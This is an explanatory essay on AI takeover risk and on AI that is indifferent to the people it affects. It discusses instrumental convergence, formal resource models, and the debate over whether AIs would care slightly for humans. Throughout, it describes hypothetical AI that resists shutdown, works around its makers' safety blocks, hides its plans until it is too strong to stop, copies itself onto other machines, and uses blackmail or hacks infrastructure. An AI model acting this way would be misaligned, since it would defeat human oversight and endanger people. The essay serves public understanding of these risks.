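# Would people accept AI that treats them as an inconvenience? Indifferent AI, takeover and public demand for control

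## What would it mean for AI to treat humans as an inconvenience?

Many researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a very capable system would pursue its own goals and give little or no weight to the people it happened to affect, whereas films tend to show machines that hate or fear humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a much-repeated version of the researchers' view in October 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. A teacher of AI had written to him about "The Terminator Conversation", in which students assume that the danger is an evil machine. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the danger. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, in an exchange that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. They would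 go ahead even though they do not hate ants, and Hawking advised against putting humanity in the ants' position.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, also told this story the same month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI and had Hawking on its scientific advisory board. Hawking repeated the passage almost word for word in his last writings, excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

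The picture Hawking was correcting comes from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, and CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) presented his answer as a reply to fears of a "Skynet-like evil". Skynet is the films' villain, a computer network that runs American strategic defence without human decisions. In the second film it becomes self-aware a few weeks after going online. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia in the correct expectation that Russia will strike back at the United States. HAL, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also turns on its crew to preserve itself. (The article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, dismisses both plots as a misunderstanding of AI.)

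Skynet attacks because of something people are about to do, so an operator who gave up the off switch might in principle have had something to offer it. The ants in the valley are flooded for reasons unrelated to anything they might do, so no promise from them would have stopped the flooding.

### Five stances towards people

Hatred, fear and disregard do not exhaust the possibilities. A system can stand towards people in at least five ways.

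| Stance | What the system does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Harms people as an end in itself, even at some cost to its other goals | A vandal scratches a stranger's car |
| Sees a threat | Acts to disable people because they could stop or replace it | A householder destroys a wasps' nest by the front door |
| Sees an inconvenience | Works around people as a cost or delay, with little or no weight on their interests | A driver late for work squeezes past a cyclist |
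| Indifferent | Takes no account of people, because they do not affect its goals | An airline passenger gives no thought to the villages below |
| Caring | Counts people's interests for their own sake and gives something up for them | A parent leaves work early to look after a sick child |

Suppose a system always picks the action with the highest value of G + w × H, where G is how far the action advances the system's goal, H is how well people fare under it, and w is the weight the system puts on people. (A real system need not contain such a number; w sums up how it behaves.) A hostile system has a negative w and a caring one a clearly positive w. The other three stances all have w at or near zero, and they differ in how people affect G. If nothing people do changes G, the system is indifferent. If people slow it down or occupy something it could use, they are an inconvenience. If they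 could switch it off, and so cut G to almost nothing, they are a threat.

A system can therefore move between these three stances without any change in its values. An engineer who puts no weight on ants ignores a colony on a distant hillside, floods one in the valley behind her dam, and poisons one that is tunnelling into the dam wall. Skynet and Hawking's engineer may differ more in their circumstances than in their attitudes.

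Hawking's example is a borderline case, since ants hardly delay a dam. A village in the same valley fits the inconvenience stance better, because villagers have to move, want compensation and may go to court. Writers on AI risk tend to use "indifference" whenever w is near zero. For example, the explainer *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious* ranks indifference as a greater worry than malevolence, then describes a system that harms people "when we get in the way".

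How close w is to zero could matter a great deal, because a very powerful system might be able to spare people with almost no loss to its goal, and then even a tiny positive weight could be enough. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". Others hope for a system that does care. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested building in something like "maternal instincts", as Rafizadeh reports in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place*. Rafizadeh himself wonders whether the highest intelligence might favour kindness unprompted.

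The table also leaves out a system that finds people useful. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, an extract from a book by Gregory Stock, argues that AI would do better in space than on Earth and that humanity is nearly all Earth has to offer it. Such a system could treat people well with w at zero, for as long as they stayed useful.

### What "regards" means here

Here, saying that a machine "regards" somebody as an inconvenience describes only its conduct, not its inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. His example, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) retell in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is a chess program. The easiest way to guess its next move is often to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen, which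 doesn't require believing that it really wants anything. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* applies the same idea to a heat-seeking missile, since all that matters to the person it is chasing is that it behaves as if it had a goal.

A machine can treat people as an inconvenience without being conscious, and an observer can tell by watching what it does. Suppose a hospital delivery robot finds a porter chatting in its path one day and a collapsed patient the next, and each blocks the corridor for ten seconds. If the robot steers around both in exactly the same way, then in that corridor it treats people as an inconvenience. It could do this without contempt, which would require at least some opinion of the patient.

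Freire and colleagues wrote their review partly to warn against describing AI in human terms. They see no strong evidence that language models, the text-generating programs behind today's chatbots, have intentions in the full sense, and they argue that the words people choose for machines affect the roles people let them occupy. Rafizadeh similarly worries that talk of AI takeover projects human habits of dominance and status-seeking onto systems with a different origin. The inconvenience claim is less vulnerable to this objection than the Skynet story, since it doesn't require AI to want power. But it does assume that a system pursues goals steadily enough for us to predict its behavior by describing it as if it had intentions, which is a substantive assumption.

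### Superintelligence, alignment and control

The anthill comparison depends on a gap in ability. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A phone menu can treat callers as an inconvenience without being clever, but callers can hang up. Ants have no such option with engineers, and the worry is that people would have none with a superintelligence.

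Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Tegmark explained the ants' fate in these terms: the engineer's goals "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants", and the engineer had more power. He also brought up King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too, which shows how literal obedience can go badly wrong. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants*, reverses the ant comparison to argue that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

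Tegmark's telling of the anthill story also passes over the fact that the engineer is aligned with the power company and its customers. She does what they want, and the ants drown because protecting them isn't part of her job. An AI system could likewise do just what its owner intends and treat everyone else as an inconvenience. Alignment in this narrow sense protects the people whose intentions the system follows, but it doesn't determine who those people are.

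A control measure is any rule, device or procedure that lets people limit, correct or stop an AI system. The simplest example is an off switch, meaning any reliable way to shut the system down, but spending limits and rules requiring a human to approve certain decisions also count. These measures are separate from alignment, which concerns what a system tries to do. They give people a way to respond when it tries to do something they didn't intend. In the third Terminator film, the heroes set out to break into Skynet's core, but discover that there is no core to switch off because the program now runs on thousands of servers around the world.

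### From poor service to death as a side effect

When AI treats people as an inconvenience, the harm can range from ten lost minutes to death. In mild cases, a service ignores people or overrules them. A phone line sends a caller back through the same menu, or a heating app resets the temperature a tenant has just chosen. The harm is greater when the service decides on loans or benefit payments, and greater still when the person has nowhere else to go.

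In more serious cases, people lose land or livelihoods. Dams displace villages as well as anthills, and the officials who order them need not dislike the villagers. Hawking described how an AI could cause similar harm in the same Reddit session. Drawing on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he expected an extremely intelligent AI to take resources from humans as a step towards whatever goal it had. A goal that a system pursues only because it helps with another is called an instrumental goal.

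Hawking's answer about unemployment complicates the scale. He wrote that if machines produce everything, people can live in luxury, or most of them can end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing the wealth. In the second case, the owners are the ones disregarding people, and the machines may be perfectly obedient. Someone who loses a living this way may not much care whether the owners or the machines treated them as an inconvenience.

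In the most extreme case, AI systems pursue their own strange purposes "and we die as a side effect", as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* describes an AI that encloses the sun to capture its energy, which would freeze the Earth even though the AI needed nothing from the people on it. However, *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a machine of general human-level ability or beyond (AGI), even one with the wrong goals, would be more likely to cooperate with people or keep out of their way.

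The phone menu may put as little weight on the caller as the sun-enclosing machine puts on humanity, but it has less power. A system's position on this scale therefore does not measure how little it cares.

### Three senses of acceptance

Whether people would accept such treatment depends on whether "accept" means using a system, tolerating it for lack of a choice, or endorsing it on reflection. If a navigation app sends a commuter down a slower road to even out traffic, she may keep using it because it is still better than a paper map. A man whose town has only an automated benefits office tolerates it because he has no choice. Either of them would endorse the system only if they would still approve of it knowing how it weighed their interests and having a real alternative. Usage figures show how many people use a system, but not how many of them are content with it and how many have no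 alternative.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures with advanced AI from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and some of them illustrate how the three senses differ. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society by strict rules and most people think this is a good thing, so they endorse being overruled. In "Zookeeper", an AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate, so at most they tolerate it. In "Descendants", AI replaces humanity, yet people see it as parents see a gifted child. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources (Conn does not say which), so nobody is left to accept the outcome. These are one physicist's thought experiments and give no evidence of real opinion. They do make it plausible that endorsement would depend on more than how much power the AI held, since an AI rules in both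 "Benevolent Dictator" and "Zookeeper" but most people endorse its rule only in the first.

No known survey directly measures whether people would accept an indifferent AI. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to study related questions, such as how people react when a machine overrules them. Any answer has to be inferred from that work, separately for each sense of "indifferent."

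## Why might a capable AI find humans in its way?

Hawking's anthill illustrates a more general argument about goals. Steve Omohundro, whose work Hawking drew on, gave an early version, arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care (Omohundro, 2008). The argument's most quoted sentence comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and expanded on it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Soares restated it for doubters in a 2023 forum post, *But why would the AI kill us*. The argument, pieced together from these works, is roughly as follows.

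1. A system pursues a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. More resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any goal.
3. People use many of the same resources, and they can interrupt the system.
4. Unless people's interests count in the goal itself, people affect the system's choices only as a cost (or, while they are useful, as an asset).

The system then has a reason to work around people, or to remove them, whenever that costs less than the alternatives.

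### From a goal to a conflict

The goal in the first premise need not be sinister. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, gave the examples of making paperclips, winning an election and detecting potential terrorists. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

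Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine might not see that trampling on people is wrong, contrary to many people's first reaction. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. A machine could likewise plan superbly without grasping moral truths, even if such truths exist and would move any fully rational being. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to name the premise he rejected in the case for AI risk, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

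However, the orthogonality thesis only concerns which goals are possible, while much of the disagreement described below is about which goals the usual training methods tend to produce.

In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, which is close to the worst possible outcome by its own standard, so it will try to prevent a shutdown. More computing power would help it play, so it will also try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. He thought it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

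Omohundro's remarks on barriers bear most directly on inconvenience. Suppose the makers of a system worry that it will rewrite its own code, so they block its access to that code. Omohundro expected that if rewriting the code would serve the system's goal, the system would treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the work. It would have nothing against its makers, but their safety rule would be in its way.

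Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and keeping its present aims. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want, without having any drive to file. An AI could likewise avoid shutdown because being shut down would interfere with its goals.

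Bostrom claims only that these goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, another computer would always help a robot that has to win as many games as possible, but it would be much less useful to one that has to finish a single game by six o'clock and then stop.

The third premise is that the AI could use resources that people need or are made of. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was discussing an AI that could rearrange the whole solar system with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. The premise doesn't require such technology, since a system that needed only land, water or electricity would still compete with people for them.

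Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argue that a powerful AI could use the resources of both space and the Earth. They are answering the common objection that space holds so much matter and energy that the AI could leave the Earth alone. To expect it to spare the Earth, one would have to show that stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, another 100 million joules in living matter. The living matter therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the system could burn it only once. This suggests that a long-lived system would have more use for the land and the sunlight, and people need both.

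Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a mathematical model of the fourth premise, in which the universe consists of separate regions. An agent uses resources in each region, may gain resources there, and adds up its scores for all the regions. It is indifferent to a region if its score for that region stays the same whatever happens there. They prove that if the agent can extract resources from such a region without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every one of its best strategies takes something from the region. In the model, the agent trades with the inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than force.

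Their toy example, the Bit Universe, also includes regions the agent cares about. Each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible, and it can burn a digit for a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip one. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns nearly everything. In a region it cares about, it turns digits into ones and burns nearly all the rest. Inhabitants who preferred some other pattern would be worse off in both cases.

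The proofs are short, as the two authors acknowledge, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Their agent always finds the best possible plan, while real systems use rules of thumb and make mistakes. A system that settled for a good-enough result, an idea they credit to Herbert Simon, might leave people alone. But they warn that such a system could still build a powerful helper without that restraint, since this could be an effective way to get a good-enough result.

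### A site with residents

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the premises fit together. A system wants to build on a site that is worth 100 units to it, and people live there. It would lose 5 units by paying them to move, or 3 by building on a slightly worse site. If it overrode the residents, its expected loss would be 1 unit for the trouble, plus 100 units times the chance that they stop the project. The system puts no weight on the residents' interests, so it picks the option with the smallest expected loss.

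| Option | Cost if residents have a 20% chance of stopping it | Cost if they have a 1% chance | Cost at 1% if the system gives their harm weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the residents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Override the residents | 21 | 2 | 2 + 50w |

The system builds elsewhere at a 20% chance and overrides the residents at 1%, with the switch at 2%. Its attitude to them is the same in both cases, but in the first they keep their homes and could easily believe that the system respects them.

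Bostrom calls a dangerous version of this switch a "treacherous turn". An AI that is too weak to get away with a plan may hide it until nobody can resist, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what it will do later.

Now suppose the system cares a little about the residents. Overriding them harms them by 50 units, and the system gives that harm weight w, as in the formula for the five stances. If the chance of being stopped is 1%, the system loses 2 + 50w by overriding them, which is more than it loses by building elsewhere once w exceeds 0.02. The system could value its own goal almost fifty times as highly as the residents' welfare, unit for unit, and still build elsewhere.

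Such a small weight is enough only because the other site is nearly as good, so overriding the residents saves the system just one unit. If there were no other site and the residents wanted 42 units to leave, overriding them would save 40 units, and w would have to exceed 0.8. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result, that an agent's slight care for a region fails to protect it when, by the agent's own scoring, it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region.

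### Would a little care be enough?

Whether slight care would save people from a superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much time and how many resources it would lose by sparing them. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, gives a rough estimate. He imagines misaligned AIs that have already taken power and are quickly expanding industry. If they gave people no thought, the expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. On those figures, a minuscule w could be enough to save people.

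In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares writes that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, at least if the care has to survive as the system becomes far more capable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with him at length. A September 2024 forum thread, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, reprinted their exchange because the question still seemed unresolved.

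Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the wishes of weaker creatures, including creatures with no power to demand it. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. He argues that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to pick up a kind one, and that little would remove a kind preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy. AI systems also learn by imitating people, in a setting where kindness to people is rewarded. He grants that a system would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

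Soares's reply focused on the type of care an AI would have. He accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he thinks there are many more wrong ways. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, leaving only the most careful people unharmed. He also doubts that humans are kind in the right way. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilization, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship more than give it what it asked for.

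*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists further ways slight care could go wrong. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Conitzer describes a similar case in which humans serve ants. They get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to ant colonies, where some of the ants die before the humans finish the rescue.

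In the site example, Christiano is mostly arguing about the size of w, and Soares about whether the system is measuring the right harm. Suppose the system cares only about whether the residents have shelter. It counts moving them into shipping containers as 5 units of harm, where the residents would have said 50. It then leaves them alone only if w exceeds 0.2, ten times the earlier figure.

Christiano's answer to this is partly persuasive. People who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help usually try something else. An AI that cared about human preferences could ask people whether they wanted to move into containers. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of those who already exist, which is more modest than kindness and would lead it to leave people alone without doing anything for them. During the exchange,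 Soares moved slightly towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and alter them to suit itself.

Nobody can test any of this on a superintelligence, and guesses vary widely. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A reader who accepted his basic argument put the figure at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt also says slight care could fail to protect people, for instance if several AIs were competing for resources and none could risk the delay.

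Even the optimists in this dispute think an AI takeover could kill billions of people. Greenblatt's overall guess is that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people die, with a 25% chance of extinction. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions. Survivors might also be badly off. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a trace of concern for people could destroy the biosphere and keep them alive in a shelter.

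### How an inconvenience becomes a threat

A system might harm people in the course of taking land and energy, but Soares gives a reason it might go after them deliberately. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Getting rid of people would probably be easier, he says, than protecting everything the system owns from whatever they build next. Bostrom makes a related point on the Oxford Martin School's website, saying that a superintelligent paperclip maker may predict that people will want to switch it off once they have enough paperclips.

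The same residents can therefore be both an obstacle and a danger. Suppose the residents in the site example have a 1% chance of permanently shutting the system down wherever it builds, and that a shutdown would make it lose 1,000 units. Its expected loss from that risk is 10 units. Disabling the residents would use 1 unit, plus 50w for the harm, so w must exceed 0.18 to protect them, compared with 0.02 when they were merely in the way. In this example, the residents are worse off with a slim chance of stopping the system than with no chance at all. They would be safest with so much power that any move against them was likely to fail.

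This bears on the dispute about slight care. Greenblatt thinks that a tiny motivation might well save people from industrial expansion but probably wouldn't save them from AIs that found killing useful for taking or keeping power. He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover than stronger ones, since they would have a harder time being sure of winning. (Whether a violent takeover is likely in the first place is a separate question.)

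Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out a weakness in his argument about rivals. A superintelligence would be much better than humanity at building further superintelligences, so the ones it built might be more dangerous to it than any that people built. This makes people a smaller danger, though a rival could harm the first system without being stronger than it.

### Ants, cows and horses

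Because nobody has met a superintelligence, both sides use animals to show how the powerful treat the weak. Soares's favourite example is the horse, whose population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. He concludes that people would be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around, but that being useful to it would protect them only until a better alternative was available.

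People still keep a great many cows because, Soares says, nobody can yet take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something people value more. If laboratory-grown meat succeeds, he expects the number of cows may collapse too. By the same logic, a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

Christiano draws a different lesson from cows. He argues that people do care a little about what cows want, and that they kill them to help with some other goal, not for just any trivial reason. He is probably right, but his example shows how little such care can achieve when the goal matters to the stronger side. Cows are useful and attract some sympathy, but most still live and die on terms that suit their owners.

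Bostrom prefers the example of the great apes, because they are stronger than we are. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he asks whether the apes would stand a much better chance if every human had an off switch on the back of the neck. He means that the apes' problem is the gap in intelligence, which a simple physical advantage wouldn't close.

All these comparisons have humans as the powerful species, so they show only how one kind of mind behaves. They also leave out the fact that people design AI. Conitzer calls his own ant comparison "very much broken" for this reason, since humans and ants both evolved. Developers can choose what a system learns from, test it, retrain it and decline to release it. Ants and horses had no such influence over humans, which is a reason to expect AI to show us more consideration than engineers show ants.

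How much more depends on how well developers can make a system care about people. In their online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's AIs as "grown rather than crafted" and think the available training methods are too crude to make a system care in the right way. Developers can look for bad signs while a system is still weak, but the system in the site example would show none, because at a 20% chance of being stopped it builds elsewhere, just as a system that cared about the residents would.

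## Would that lead to a Skynet-style takeover?

A system that treats people as an inconvenience would not necessarily try to overthrow them, and the one in the site example never does. In a Skynet-style takeover, a machine turns on humanity and seizes power suddenly and violently. Few of the people who worry about AI expect a machine to turn on humanity in this way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who thought it more likely that a dangerous machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way". The dispute is over whether an indifferent machine would have reason to seize power suddenly, and whether it would succeed.

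### Reasons to doubt a sudden takeover

The Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* rejects the plots about HAL and Skynet and traces the link people make between intelligence and a desire to dominate to our evolutionary history. Intelligence was the key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, so people assume that a clever machine would want to dominate too. But intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and doesn't by itself create a drive to rule. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

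This answers the fear of a machine that craves power, but Hawking's engineer harms ants without any urge to dominate them, and Omohundro's chess robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. The article's remark that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people who warn of a takeover rely on. The point about evolution has also weakened since developers began training AI on human writing. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier notes that the most capable systems learn from text that encodes human values and ways of thinking. She finds this mildly reassuring, though human writing presumably also carries some of people's interest in status.

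Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, made a more practical objection in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He argued that doomsday scenarios require a long series of conditions, and that disaster is averted if any one of them fails. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. At 90% each, they would all be met 59% of the time. The number of conditions is therefore weak evidence about the risk without estimates of how likely each one is. Shermer also counted on slow progress to give people time to build in checks, but AI has since advanced much faster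 than he assumed.

He also quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. They might well notice, but they would then have to agree quickly to switch off something that banks, hospitals and armies may rely on by that point, and do so before the system had copied itself elsewhere. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would also hide as much as it could. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks people have better tools for noticing than pessimists assume, because cheap language models could read everything a more powerful system writes, including its stored memories and emails, and warn people. He also expects job losses, scams and other visible disruption to alarm the public long before a superintelligence exists.

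Even an unscrupulous AI would have to find a takeover worth the effort. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses her own wish for some good romance as an example. Ruling the universe would help a little if it took no effort, but she argues that it would take so much that the idea is laughable, as it is for nearly every human goal. In another example, superintelligent systems try to raise Amazon's market share. Everybody ends up buying incredible amounts from Amazon, but murdering humanity never looks like the best strategy. She also thinks a system would need long-term goals to have a reason to take over. Someone who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't use up her time gathering resources to play better chess.

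How reassuring this is depends on how difficult and risky a takeover would be, and it would become less so as AI grows more capable. The system in the site example left the residents alone only while they had a real chance of stopping it. Grace accepts that taking over would be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the obvious one. Nobody knows. The difficulty also depends on what other AIs exist. Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist before any superintelligence does, and some of them might get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of those agents on their side. An AI might also avoid the fight by leaving for space, where resources are plentiful and nobody objects, but it could still strip the Earth too, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen and Soares give.

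A machine might gain more by trading with people than by treating them as an obstacle. In a later post, *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace argues that ants could do useful jobs for us and that we don't trade with them largely because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us. Soares's argument about cows still applies, though, if the machine can build itself a better partner. People could also keep trading with machines but earn too little to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 units a day to the machines, while the land that grows her food would earn 5 units a day as the site of a data centre. She could sell her work every day and still go hungry, because she couldn't afford to pay as much for the use of the land as a data centre would.

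Grace's most original objection is that useful AI may not pursue goals in the way arguments for takeover assume. Those arguments tend to assume something close to utility maximization, which means always taking the action that scores best by a fixed measure of outcomes. No physical system can do that perfectly, because the calculations are too hard, so real systems fall somewhere on a range. At one end is a thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows, and near the far end is one that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace expects businesses to choose systems well short of that end. She imagines a robot made of simple reflexes (if it is in the hallway, it goes north) that tidies a house reliably and never looks for strange new ways to do it. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow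 the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

In August 2022, Grace sketched one possible future in which the market mostly wanted programs like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies have since put enormous effort into agents, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads to the takeover they fear. Kraus quotes them as saying that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". That may be so, but an agent that works single-mindedly on a program for a day need not have any plans for the day after. Grace's distinction still matters, though the pressure to sell more determined agents is stronger now than it was in 2022.

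### How fast could AI spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think AI could become very capable and still change the world slowly. They call this view AI as Normal Technology, after their 2025 essay, and by "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt.

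In a guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that each stage has its own limits, and that a better model removes few of them. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were choosing them on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Many limits on AI's power, such as regulation and professional liability, lie outside the AI, so a system couldn't escape them by improving its own design. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that a machine without a body would probably need to take over.

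The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, usually without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. The two figures can't describe the same habit, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as use.

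Hospitals hardly matter for a sudden takeover, though. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter are the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can put its newest model to work on the next one straight away, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, which is at least part of such a loop. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard, but several incidents with AI agents in 2026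 make that look optimistic.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes a stark recent argument that AI would take over. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system produces good outputs, but they can't tell from those numbers what its goals are. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells the book's comparison with sucralose. Evolution led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, but their descendants invented a sweetener with no energy in it. An AI trained to please people could similarly end up pursuing something far from human happiness, and it would then direct resources to that goal.

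A takeover depends on the further claim that people would lose a conflict with such an AI. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. Raising an adult takes about twenty years, while copying a program takes minutes, and all the copies could work day and night towards the same goal. The book argues that even AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. Without a body, it could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, and later break into the computers that run critical infrastructure.

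An indifferent AI could take over more easily if people had already given it control of weapons. Skynet doesn't need to raise its own army because its makers put it in charge of strategic defence, which may be the most realistic part of the films. States have a reason to give AI this kind of control, since a country that relies on human soldiers and analysts may fall behind one that doesn't.

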